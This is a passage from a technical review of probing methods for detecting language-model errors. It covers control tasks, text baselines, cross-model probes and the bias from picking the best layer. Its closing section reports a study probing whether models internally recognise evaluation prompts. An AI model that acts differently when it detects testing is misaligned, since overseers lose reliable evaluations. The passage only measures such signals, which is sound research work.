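A probe's loss equals the loss of a perfect readout plus a penalty, never negative, for how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Subtracting the probe's loss from the initial uncertainty therefore gives a minimum for how much information the states contain about whether an answer is wrong. When half the answers are wrong, the initial uncertainty is 0.69 nats. If a linear probe has a loss of 0.50 and a neural network has a loss of 0.40, the minimum is 0.19 nats using the linear probe and 0.29 using the network. The network's minimum is closer to the true amount, so on this view researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex.

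But Pimentel and colleagues also prove that if different texts always produce different states, the states contain exactly as much information about any label as the text does. This limits what such an estimate can show about a model, because a perfect probe would measure how well the text predicts the label. It could not distinguish a model that has detected its own error from one that has merely recorded the words, and it would do equally well on an untrained network that produced different states for different texts.

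Their experiments show how far real estimates are from this ideal. They trained neural networks to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from the states of BERT, an early language model, and from fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. BERT gave the higher estimate in only five languages. In Turkish its estimate was lower by 4.2 percent of the total uncertainty, although in theory the states can't contain less information than the bare words. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to limited training data. They conclude that researchers should measure how easily a probe can extract information, but they leave open how to define ease. The only possible definition they mention is the usable information of Xu, Zhao and colleagues, which fixes a family of readouts beforehand.

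Their advice suits anyone who wants a detector. A user who needs a warning about a wrong sum doesn't care whether the model or the probe did the addition, so the best choice is the probe with the highest held-out score that is practical to run. Claiming that the model itself represents the error also requires showing that the probe didn't compute it. The gains from attention probes and neural networks can therefore be good reasons to deploy those probes without being evidence that the model represents the error.

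### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measure a probe's own contribution with a control task, in which the labels are arbitrary. Their main example is predicting parts of speech from the states of ELMo, another early language model. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. The word "run" might always count as an adverb, for instance. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

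| Probe | Real task, percent | Control task, percent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points more accurate on the arbitrary one. Its small advantage on the real task could easily come from memorising words. Cutting the network to ten hidden units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task and removed much of its ability to memorise. A suitable L2 penalty or a smaller training set also helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help. It raised the large network's accuracy on the arbitrary task to 93.4 percent.

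Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. Another problem is that control accuracy depends on the states as well as the probe. The same kind of linear probe reached 71.2 percent on ELMo's first layer and 65.2 percent on its second, presumably because the second layer makes individual words harder to recognise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem. A probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48 percent on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper ranked it the most selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative that does not require tuning probes for selectivity. It measures how compactly one can encode the labels given the states, so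 a probe scores worse if it needs more parameters or more examples.

High selectivity helps to rule out memorisation, but it can't rule out a probe that has learned a general rule. The network that learned to add would do well on real sums and badly on arbitrary labels, so it would be highly selective even though it computed the sums itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the states encode the property.

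Control tasks also need adapting before they are useful for correctness probes, because they rely on words recurring between training and test data, and questions usually don't recur. If every question gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new questions, so every control AUROC is about 0.5 and subtracting it doesn't help measure a probe's capacity. The control labels must depend on something that recurs, such as a topic or a position in the text.

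*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes such a control. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run of the model. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between labels and states. The real probes beat their controls by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their scores.

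### A nonlinear decoder with a control

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested six recent models on twelve tasks, such as naming a capital city or giving the past tense of a verb. In ten of the 72 model-task combinations, adding a vector to the hidden states made the model perform the task, yet applying the model's own output layer to the intermediate states never recovered the answer. Nadaf then trained a neural-network probe with 1,024 hidden units on the states to predict the answer itself rather than whether the model's answer was correct. As a control, Nadaf trained an identical network on labels shuffled among the inputs.

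The clearest success came when the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B had to give a word's first letter. The output layer put the right letter among its top ten guesses in 8.1 percent of cases. At layer 38 of 42, the neural network did so in 91.2 percent of cases and its control in 34.6 percent, for a selectivity of 0.57. The network recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations.

The control was most useful on a task that asked for an object's usual colour. The network had the right colour among its top ten guesses 82 to 88 percent of the time, but the control reached 88 to 99 percent. There are so few common colours that ten guesses usually include the right one, whatever the object is. Without the control, Nadaf would have concluded that all six models' states contained the answer.

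The result for first letters has three limits:

- The test words were new to the probe, so the control could not use memorised labels. It scored about what ten guesses among 26 letters would give (0.38). The control therefore accounts for lucky guessing, but not for a network that learned to work out the first letter from information about the word's spelling.
- Nadaf compared the network with the model's output layer, which had no training for this purpose. A trained linear probe might have done just as well, so the jump from 0.081 to 0.912 does not show that the information was nonlinear.
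- With 86 words in total and a fifth of them held out, the test covered only about 17 different words.

A correctness probe scored by AUROC already has protection against lucky guessing, because a probe that ignores its input scores 0.5.

### Classifiers that see only the text

Another check is to train a classifier on the same text without access to the model's hidden states. If it predicts errors equally well, the probe's score is no evidence that the states contain anything beyond the text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin ran this comparison on synthetic logic questions. The probe averaged the model's states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, then applied a linear function. The test used only answers in which the model had not stated a conclusion within those 48 tokens.

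Kirin compared the probe with three text classifiers. The simplest used counts of words and short strings of characters. For the other two, Kirin fine-tuned the language models DeBERTa-v3-large and Qwen2.5-1.5B on the task. Kirin then repeated the test on 1,164 questions that required longer proofs. The last column gives the share of 73 answer pairs from this second set that were ranked in the right order. Each pair has a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

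| Classifier | First set | Second set | Second set, same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.758 | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| Word and character counts | 0.641 | – | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.719 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 | 0.651 | 0.616 |

On the first set, the probe beat word counts by 0.118 (95 percent interval 0.032 to 0.206), but DeBERTa did about as well as the probe. Qwen, though larger than DeBERTa, did much worse. If word counts had been the only baseline, the probe's lead would have looked like good evidence for information beyond the text. A weak text classifier may miss information that is in the text, so beating one is little evidence that the probe uses anything more.

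DeBERTa's result was sensitive to how the answers were labeled. Some answers state more than one conclusion, and the original labels were based on the last. When Kirin used the first conclusion instead, DeBERTa dropped to 0.523 while the probe reached 0.777. However, only 29 wrong answers remained in that test, and Kirin trained DeBERTa with a single random seed. On the second set, where all labels were based on the first conclusion, DeBERTa again matched the probe.

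Question difficulty accounted for much of what the probe could predict. On the second set, the model's token probabilities and six facts about the question, such as proof depth and prompt length, gave an AUROC of 0.681, almost the same as the hidden states. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the interval for the gain included zero (−0.006 to 0.109). The comparison put the probe at a disadvantage because one of the six facts was which option was correct, which no detector would have for a new question.

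Difficulty can't explain the results for two answers to the same question, but differences in their text can. In 78 percent of the 237 such pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner than the right one. Kirin's probe ordered 76 percent of those pairs correctly, but only 52 percent of the rest. It seems to have detected reasoning that was heading for an early, wrong conclusion, which even simple word counts could detect.

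These comparisons undermine the claim that the hidden states reveal something a reader could not get from the text. They don't show that the model lacks information about its errors. DeBERTa's whole network had to be fine-tuned to match a linear function of the model's hidden states, so the information was easy to extract from those states.

A text-classifier baseline is especially important for probes that combine many tokens, because these probes can pick up length, repetition, phrasing and the timing of the conclusion, all of which are visible in the text. The classifier must therefore receive exactly the tokens that the probe reads. If the probe reads 48 tokens and the classifier reads only the prompt, the probe may score higher because it has more text.

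### Probes on another model's states

A researcher can give the text to another language model and probe that model's states instead of using the bare text. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) did this with three models of similar size in *Masked by Consensus*.

Each probe uses the state at the end of a question to predict whether a particular model will answer it correctly. The state comes either from that model or from a different one given the same question. The models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. If a model has private information about its own success, a probe on its own states should predict that success more accurately than a probe on another model's states.

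On full test sets, a probe on the model's own states usually didn't outperform a probe on another model's states. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding an advantage for the model's own states, since two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of maths problems. A probe that detects whether Gemma will succeed therefore also predicts fairly well whether Llama will. They retested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The table gives the AUROC of the probe on the model's own states minus that of the best probe on another model's states, averaged over layers. The other models here include the larger Qwen-3-32B.

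| Factual questions | Gemma, all | Gemma, disagreements | Llama, all | Llama, disagreements | Qwen2.5, all | Qwen2.5, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | +0.017 | +0.023 | +0.002 | +0.032 | −0.005 | +0.016 |
| TriviaQA | +0.018 | +0.034 | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.010 | +0.015 |
| HotpotQA | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.007 | +0.015 |

On disagreements, each model's own states did better on all three sets of factual questions, and seven of the nine differences were statistically significant. They had no such advantage on maths problems. Neural-network probes showed the same pattern, so the linear readout alone doesn't explain the missing advantage in maths.

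Ashuach and colleagues report a factual advantage of about 5 percent, meaning that a model's own probe closes about 5 percent of the gap between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score. For Gemma on the TriviaQA disagreements, a difference of 0.034 closes 6.8 percent of that gap, so the best other probe scores 0.50 and Gemma's own scores about 0.53. The same arithmetic gives own-model AUROCs between about 0.50 and 0.57 for all nine disagreement results, whereas Gemma's own probe reaches about 0.75 on the full TriviaQA test set. Any private information the probes found was barely enough to predict which of two disagreeing models was right.

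The test also exaggerates the advantage of using a model's own states. A probe trained on Gemma's states to predict Llama's success will give weight to signs that Gemma will succeed, because the two models usually succeed together. On questions that only one model gets right, these signs predict the wrong outcome and lower the probe's score. The gap is still evidence that the states contain something specific to each model, since general difficulty would help both probes equally. But it doesn't measure how much a model's own states add. Comparing a probe trained on both models' states with one trained on the other model's states alone would measure that more directly.

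Much of the signal on full test sets may reflect how familiar the topic is to the model. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and ran the model on those, probes kept 54 to 75 percent of their advantage over chance on the factual sets. On GSM1K, a set of school maths problems, the probes did no better than chance.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, made a similar comparison after the model had answered. They trained classifiers to find the token where a false passage begins, using the states of either the model that wrote the text or another model reading it. The reading model's states worked as well or better, even in a case where that model was smaller. Good detection therefore need not depend on information available only in the writing model's states. Those states may still contain information about the error, since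 the reading model could have done well by encoding a fact that the writing model got wrong.

Their results also give little support to complex readouts. On text by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a neural network that judged each token separately found the starts of false passages with an AUROC of 0.900. A much larger classifier, which used BERT to combine tokens, reached 0.895. The larger classifier did slightly better on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure better suited to rare events, with 0.362 against 0.330. Both figures come from a single training run.

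### Equal tuning and equal data

A richer readout can also look better because the simpler one was badly trained, as happened when Lee and colleagues gave their linear probe too weak a penalty. A fair comparison uses the same states, labels and splits, and tries the same number of settings for each readout. Using the same penalty value for both is not enough, because it restrains a linear function and a neural network to different degrees. Ashuach and colleagues tried two penalty strengths for their linear probes but only one for their neural networks, so their otherwise careful comparison was slightly uneven.

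Hewitt and Liang found that a smaller training set made part-of-speech probes more selective with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that reading the tags takes fewer examples than memorising arbitrary ones. Researchers could test for a similar difference in correctness probes by training both the simple and the stronger probe on growing shares of the data. If the stronger probe's advantage appears with a few hundred examples, it is more likely to come from information the model has already made accessible. If it appears only with many thousands, it may come from a rule the probe has learned, though a large probe may also need that many examples just to read a complicated signal.

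Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained linear and neural-network probes in the same way to separate true statements from false ones. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on simple statements. They then made the statements less familiar through typos, unusual word order, negation or translation, and retrained the probes on each altered version. As the text became less probable to the model, both probes got worse at almost the same rate, with standardised slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the network. If the unfamiliar wording had merely moved the information into a nonlinear form, the network's performance should have declined less. The signal both probes use seems to depend on wording.

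### What each check supports

Suppose an attention probe or a neural network beats a single-token linear probe by 0.08 in AUROC on new questions. For a detector, that is enough if the new questions resemble those it will face. For a claim about the model, the meaning of the gain depends on which checks it passes:

| Check | If the gain remains | If the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tuning and data | The readout itself helps | The simpler probe was badly trained |
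| Control task with a recurring feature | Memorising that feature does not explain it | The probe may only have learned the feature |
| Text classifier on the same tokens | The states make the information easier to extract than that classifier finds it in the text | The text is enough, so the gain is no evidence of anything hidden in the states |
| Another model's states | The gain may involve something specific to this model | General difficulty or shared knowledge could explain it |

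The text classifier matters most when a probe improves when given more tokens. Liu and colleagues found such an improvement when they averaged an answer's states before applying the same network. Mean pooling has as many weights as a single-token linear probe, so extra capacity can't explain the improvement, but extra text could. A single-head attention probe adds only one vector, but it can learn to give telling words more weight, so it needs the same check.

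The first check for a neural network probe that reads one token is to tune it and the linear probe equally, which takes little compute and has already removed some apparent gains. If a gain remains, its interpretation depends on the task. On trivia questions that share no facts with the training set, a small network has little opportunity to work out the answer itself, so a gain would be fair evidence that the model's state holds a nonlinear signal. On arithmetic, the network could have learned to do the sums, and none of the four checks fully rules this out.

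## Why the best layer's score is too high, and by how much

Selection optimism is the amount by which the best layer's reported score exceeds its expected score on new answers. It arises because each layer's measured score depends partly on which answers happen to be in the test set, and the layer with the highest score is often one that scores better on those answers than it would on new ones. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

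### Where the bias comes from

Let aₗ be the true AUROC of the probe at layer l, meaning the score it would get on an unlimited supply of new answers. Its measured AUROC on one test set is

mₗ = aₗ + eₗ,

where the error eₗ averages zero over many possible test sets. Any single layer's score is therefore unbiased. Now let k be the layer with the highest true AUROC. The highest measured score is never below mₖ, since layer k is one of the candidates, and mₖ averages aₖ. So

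average of max(m₁, m₂, …) ≥ aₖ.

The two sides are equal only if layer k has the highest measured score on every test set. Otherwise another layer sometimes scores higher by chance, which raises the average above aₖ.

Suppose layers A and B have true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.78. Each measured AUROC is either 0.03 too high or 0.03 too low, with equal probability, and the two errors are independent.

| Errors at A and B | Measured, A | Measured, B | Reported score | True score of chosen layer |
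|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03, +0.03 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| +0.03, −0.03 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| −0.03, +0.03 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| −0.03, −0.03 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.795 |

The reported score averages 0.81, but the chosen layer's true score averages 0.795, so the selection optimism is 0.015. The reported score is too low in the fourth case, so a single study's score can be too low even though reported scores are too high on average.

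### Optimism is not the same as a bad choice

The 0.015 in the example is the sum of two amounts. The average reported score is 0.01 above the true score of the best layer, and the chosen layer's true score is on average 0.005 below it, because layer B wins one time in four. In general,

selection optimism = (average reported score − best true score) + (best true score − average true score of the chosen layer).

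The last bracket is the loss from picking a worse layer. Neither bracket can be negative, so selection optimism is always at least as large as the loss, and it can be much larger. If all layers have the same true AUROC, the loss is zero, but the highest score is still inflated. Conversely, if a researcher fixes the layer before seeing any scores, there is no selection optimism, but the loss may be large if that layer is a bad one.

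Lee and colleagues measured that kind of loss on prepared answers. The average AUROC was 0.952 at the best layer, 0.941 at the middle layer, 0.918 at the last layer and 0.910 a quarter of the way up. The best layer here is the oracle layer, the one that scores highest on the evaluation data. Because its score is the maximum of noisy scores, it may not be the truly best layer, and the losses measured against it may be slightly overstated.

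Noise rarely causes losses as large as these, because it mostly changes the ranking of layers whose true scores are close. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, the five layers that Lee and colleagues selected all scored above 0.93, and the best scored 0.943. In Di Cicco's study of failing programs, layer 30 was selected in 16 of 50 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. The layers next to layer 30 had scores statistically indistinguishable from its own, so choosing a neighbour would have made little difference to the detector.

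Cawley and Talbot (2010) show in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias in a score used to choose between models. If a method underestimated every layer's AUROC by 0.02, the ranking would stay the same and the researcher would still choose the best layer. Random errors that differ between layers change the ranking and also inflate the selected layer's score.

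### Thirty-two layers and 200 answers

The size of the bias depends first on how noisy a single AUROC is. A common approximation, the Hanley–McNeil formula, gives its variance for a true AUROC of A, with n₁ wrong answers and n₀ right ones:

variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ approximates the probability that two random wrong answers both score above the same right one, and Q₂ the probability that one wrong answer scores above two random right ones. These terms are needed because each answer takes part in many pairs, so one unusual answer affects many comparisons at once.

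For A = 0.75 and 100 answers of each kind, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643. The variance is 0.00119, and its square root, the standard error σ, is 0.034.

Suppose that a model has 32 layers, that the probe at each layer has a true AUROC of 0.75, and that the errors in the measured AUROCs are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.034. The highest of 32 independent draws from a standard Gaussian averages 2.07, so the highest measured AUROC is too high by 2.07 × 0.034 = 0.07 on average. The researcher would report about 0.82 for a probe that will average 0.75 on new answers.

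Errors at different layers are not independent, however, because every layer's probe is tested on the same answers. If the test set happens to contain unusually obvious errors, the scores rise at every layer. Neighbouring layers also have similar hidden states, since each layer only adds to a running total. A simple way to model this is to split each error into a shared part and a part specific to the layer:

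eₗ = σ[√ρ·z₀ + √(1 − ρ)·zₗ],

where z₀ and all the zₗ are independent standard Gaussian draws. Any two layers' errors then have correlation ρ. The shared part moves all the scores up or down together, so it doesn't affect which layer wins, and it averages zero. Only the specific part contributes to the bias:

selection optimism = 2.07 × σ × √(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.9, the square root is 0.32 and the optimism falls from 0.07 to 0.02. The table gives the result for other true scores and for ten times as much data.

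| True AUROC at every layer | Wrong and right answers | Standard error | Optimism, independent errors | Optimism, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 + 100 | 0.041 | 0.085 | 0.027 |
| 0.75 | 100 + 100 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.023 |
| 0.95 | 100 + 100 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 | 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.008 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

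Ten times the data cuts the optimism in the best layer's score to about a third, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The optimism is also smaller when the signal is strong. At a true AUROC of 0.95, a probe ranks almost every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer in the right order, so scores vary less from one test set to another.

The first row is the most worrying because none of the 32 probes can detect the model's errors. Yet if the errors in the probes' scores are independent, the best probe scores 0.585 on average, and one study in twenty would report more than 0.62. A researcher who compared 0.62 with the chance level of 0.5 for a single probe would find it three standard errors higher and conclude that the model's states contain a signal.

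For a given amount of noise, these figures are upper limits, because the error in the winning layer's score can't exceed the largest error at any layer. The two errors are equal when all layers have the same true score. In a real model, some layers' true scores are too low for them to win. If only five layers have a realistic chance and their true scores are equal, the factor of 2.07 drops to 1.16, and the optimism for independent errors in the 0.75 example drops from 0.07 to 0.04.

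Even a small bias can reverse a comparison. Suppose an attention probe has a true AUROC of 0.77 and 32 linear probes, one per layer, each have a true AUROC of 0.75. If the researcher fits the attention probe at one layer fixed in advance but reports the best of the linear probes, the linear result averages 0.773 even with a correlation of 0.9, so the attention probe looks slightly worse although it is better. Most of the bias cancels if the researcher searches the same layers for both methods and their scores are similar.

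Searching more layers in one model than in another causes the same problem. Suppose every layer in both models has a true AUROC of 0.75, sampling errors are independent across layers, and each layer is scored on 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. The best of 64 layers would then score 0.02 higher on average than the best of 16. Larger models usually have more layers, so a plot of best-layer scores against model size can slope upwards for this reason alone.

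### Why held-out folds do not remove the bias

Cross-validation tests each probe on answers it was not trained on, so fitting the weights w and the constant b does not inflate the score. Researchers often trust the highest cross-validated score for this reason, but choosing the layer by its score can still inflate the result.

Averaging the test results of all the folds gives a fair estimate for any layer fixed in advance. But when the researcher compares these averages to find the best layer, the same answers are used both to choose the layer and to score it. Cross-validation tests on each answer once, so with 200 answers the noise is roughly that of a test set of 200, and the best layer's score is too high by about as much as in the worked example.

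Statisticians have long distinguished between using cross-validation to select a model and using it to estimate how well the model will do. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits Stone with first clearly separating the two, as "cross-validatory choice" and "cross-validatory assessment". One set of fold results can serve either purpose, but if it serves both, the same luck that helped a model get selected can also inflate its estimated performance.

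Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested this on random training sets in which the two classes did not differ. They tuned a support vector machine to minimise the cross-validated error, and did the same with shrunken centroids, a method that compares each example with the average of each class. They measured the true error on separate test data. Since no setting could do better than chance on such data, any apparent success of the tuned classifier came from selection. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, cites this work as a demonstration that using the same cross-validation to tune a classifier and to estimate its error biases the estimate.

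Cross-validation also has a small bias in the other direction. Each probe trains on only part of the data, usually 80 or 90 percent, so it may score slightly lower than a final probe trained on all of it. This can offset some of the selection optimism but doesn't reliably cancel it, because the size of this bias depends on how quickly the probe improves with more examples, while the optimism depends on the noise and the number of candidates.

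The spread between folds measures the noise poorly, because the folds' training sets overlap and so the folds are not independent experiments. *Validating the validation*, a reanalysis of machine-learning methods for drug discovery, cites earlier simulations in which the standard error across folds considerably understated the actual error. A researcher who uses this standard error in the formula above will therefore tend to underestimate the optimism too.

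### Tokens, penalties and probe types add candidates

Researchers usually vary more than the layer. Each combination of layer, token position, penalty strength and probe type is another candidate for the highest score. The table extends the worked example, with a true AUROC of 0.75 for every candidate and 100 answers of each kind.

| Search | Candidates | Optimism, independent errors | Optimism, correlation 0.9 |
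|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers | 32 | 0.071 | 0.023 |
| The same at 4 token positions | 128 | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| The same with 5 penalties | 640 | 0.107 | 0.034 |
| The same with 2 probe types | 1,280 | 0.114 | 0.036 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Forty times as many candidates raise it by about 60 percent, because the average maximum of many Gaussian draws grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Similar candidates add even less than the table suggests. Two probes at the same layer and token that differ only in their penalty often rank the answers almost identically, so the second adds little to the bias. A probe at a different token or of a different kind is likely to make different mistakes, so it adds more.

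Di Cicco chose among 40 combinations of eight layers and five penalties without using test scores. Each test set had only about 89 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 0.035 at an AUROC of 0.88. Picking the best of the eight layers by its score on one test set could instead have added up to 0.05 to the AUROC if the layers' errors were independent, or 0.016 if their correlation were 0.9. These figures exclude any gain from also choosing the penalty that way.

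*RobustModelMaker* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on small-sample classification in which the inflation grew with the number of settings tried and was worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds. Many correctness-probe studies use samples of about this size.

### How large the bias has been in practice

Three papers on language-model probes compare their usual scores with stricter ones. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how much choosing the best layer inflates the score, although it probes for spelling, such as a word's last letter, rather than errors. The other two papers, by Lee and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues, study correctness and use nested cross-validation, in which the researcher makes every choice using only the training part of each split.

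| Study | Choices in the stricter procedure | Data | Usual score minus stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues | 12 layers | About 800 examples per task | 0.001 to 0.019 (accuracy) |
| Lee and colleagues | The full pipeline, including layers | 4,135 to 20,000 examples per dataset | At most 0.010 in either direction (AUROC) |
| Cho and colleagues | 10 numbers of directions | 817 questions | +0.005 and −0.026 (AUROC) |

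Acharya and colleagues tested 16 models on eleven tasks and split the words into three folds. For each test fold, they chose the layer that had done best on the other two. They then subtracted the resulting accuracy from the highest accuracy any single layer reached across all three folds. This difference, averaged over the models for each task, ranged from 0.001 to 0.019 across the tasks.

The bias is about as large as the theory predicts. An accuracy of 50 percent on 800 examples has a standard error of 0.018, and the highest of 12 independent Gaussian draws is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. The best layer's score could therefore be too high by up to 0.029 if the layers' errors are independent, and by about 0.009 if their correlation is 0.9. When a probe does a task almost perfectly, such as finding the first letter of a word, its score has little noise, so the bias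 should be close to zero.

Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their stricter score does not fully separate layer selection from the test data, because the accuracies used to select a layer for one fold come from probes trained partly on that fold. The differences between the scores also include a small effect besides optimism, since a choice based on two folds is less reliable than one based on three and may pick a worse layer. The differences are therefore only rough estimates, but of the three sets of estimates, only this one compares the best layer with a layer chosen on other data.

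The main finding is that asking a model about a word's spelling adds a signal that grows with model size. The researchers checked whether layer selection explained this growth, because their preliminary runs had taken the best of every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances at a high score. They later probed exactly 12 layers in every model and decided in advance to restate the preliminary results if the optimism (how much picking the best layer inflates its score) averaged more than 0.03 and rose clearly with depth. Neither condition was met. On most tasks the optimism was slightly smaller in deeper models, so selection could not explain the growth.

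Lee and colleagues' figure is reassuring but harder to interpret. They report only that nested and ordinary estimates differed by at most 0.010, without separating optimism from other causes. The full pipeline they reran averages probes from five layers, and they say it already chose those layers inside the training folds. If the ordinary estimate came from this pipeline, it contained little optimism to begin with, so the small difference doesn't show how much the single best layer's score was inflated.

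The formula suggests that this inflation was small anyway. With an AUROC of 0.94 and about 2,070 answers of each kind, roughly the size of their smallest dataset, the standard error is 0.004. Even if errors were independent across layers, the best score among 32 layers would be only 0.008 too high, and with a correlation of 0.9 between errors, only 0.002. A strong signal, plenty of data and similar scores at neighbouring layers all reduce the inflation.

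Another leak could matter more in this study. The smallest dataset has 4,135 answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions, and Lee and colleagues describe their folds as balanced by label, not grouped by question, so a probe may be tested on answers to questions it saw in training. Nested cross-validation with the same kind of folds would have the same leak, so comparing its score with the best layer's can't reveal the problem. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, their best layer scored 0.953, whereas Cho and colleagues, who kept all answers to a question together, got 0.923. The penalty and the selection of answers also differed, so the gap of 0.03 can't be attributed to the leak alone, but it is larger than any plausible selection optimism in either study.

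Cho and colleagues' two numbers don't measure how much choosing the best layer inflates a probe's score. Cho and colleagues say that the inner folds selected both the layer and the number of directions the probe uses, but the search they describe covers only the number of directions, with ten candidates between 1 and 16. They then compare the nested result with an ordinary score at a fixed eight directions. That ordinary score isn't the highest of several, so the comparison can't show how much picking the highest score would inflate the result.

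The difference of −0.026 between the ordinary and nested scores for GPT-2-Large mostly reflects a poor fixed setting, because eight directions are too many for this model. Its ordinary score is 0.761 with eight directions and 0.786 with five, while the nested procedure, which could choose a smaller number, scored 0.788. Cho and colleagues instead call the ordinary estimate conservative. For Qwen2-7B, the ordinary score is 0.916 with five directions and 0.910 with eight, and the nested score is 0.905. Using the better ordinary score gives a difference of 0.011 instead of the reported 0.005. This is closer to selection optimism, but it comes from choosing the number of directions, not the layer.

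The best-layer scores that Cho and colleagues report for eleven models therefore remain unchecked. Some indirect evidence suggests that the bias is small. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC rises steadily from 0.59 at the first layer to 0.923 at layer 16, then declines gradually to 0.87. Large independent errors would make this curve jagged. If each question contributed one right and one wrong answer, the formula gives a bias of at most 0.015 for a 32-layer model at an AUROC of 0.923, and about 0.005 with a correlation of 0.9.

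### When the best layer is far above the average

Some studies report a best layer far above the rest. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from ordinary use. At each layer, they computed the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of prompt, then used this direction to score questions from another dataset, the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), averaging over tokens. The table shows the highest AUROC of any layer and the mean over all layers for some of the 36 model variants they list.

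| Model | Layers | Best layer | Highest AUROC | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 15 | 6 | 0.860 | 0.556 |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 47 | 16 | 0.810 | 0.506 |
| Phi-4 | 38 | 19 | 0.791 | 0.505 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 35 | 4 | 0.778 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (base) | 15 | 14 | 0.770 | 0.663 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 33 | 13 | 0.755 | 0.465 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 31 | 12 | 0.595 | 0.486 |
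| Average of all 36 | | | 0.729 | 0.526 |

For 25 of the 36, the mean is within 0.05 of chance. The average gap between the highest score and the mean is 0.20, ten times the largest optimism that Acharya and colleagues measured. Nayan and colleagues interpret a large gap as a sign that only a few layers carry the signal. Selection optimism would also widen the gap, so we need to know how much of the gap comes from noise.

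Most of the gap between the highest and mean layer scores probably reflects real differences between layers on the data tested, rather than the choice of test questions. If no layer had any signal and errors were independent across layers, the test set would have to be as small as about 14 questions of each kind for the highest score among about 32 layers to average 0.73. The full dataset has 400 questions, though Nayan and colleagues used a subset for this test. The gap was almost as large when they tested ten Gemma models on a second collection of 5,733 prompts, where the highest score averaged 0.70 and the mean 0.51. With that many prompts, noise could add only about 0.02.

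But those differences may not hold on other data. The probes learned their directions on one dataset and were tested on another, so a direction may separate the new questions partly by accident, for example because it responds to a format that one kind of question uses more often. Adding more questions from the test dataset doesn't fix this. The researcher gets 47 directions by trying 47 layers and keeps the one that suits the test dataset best.

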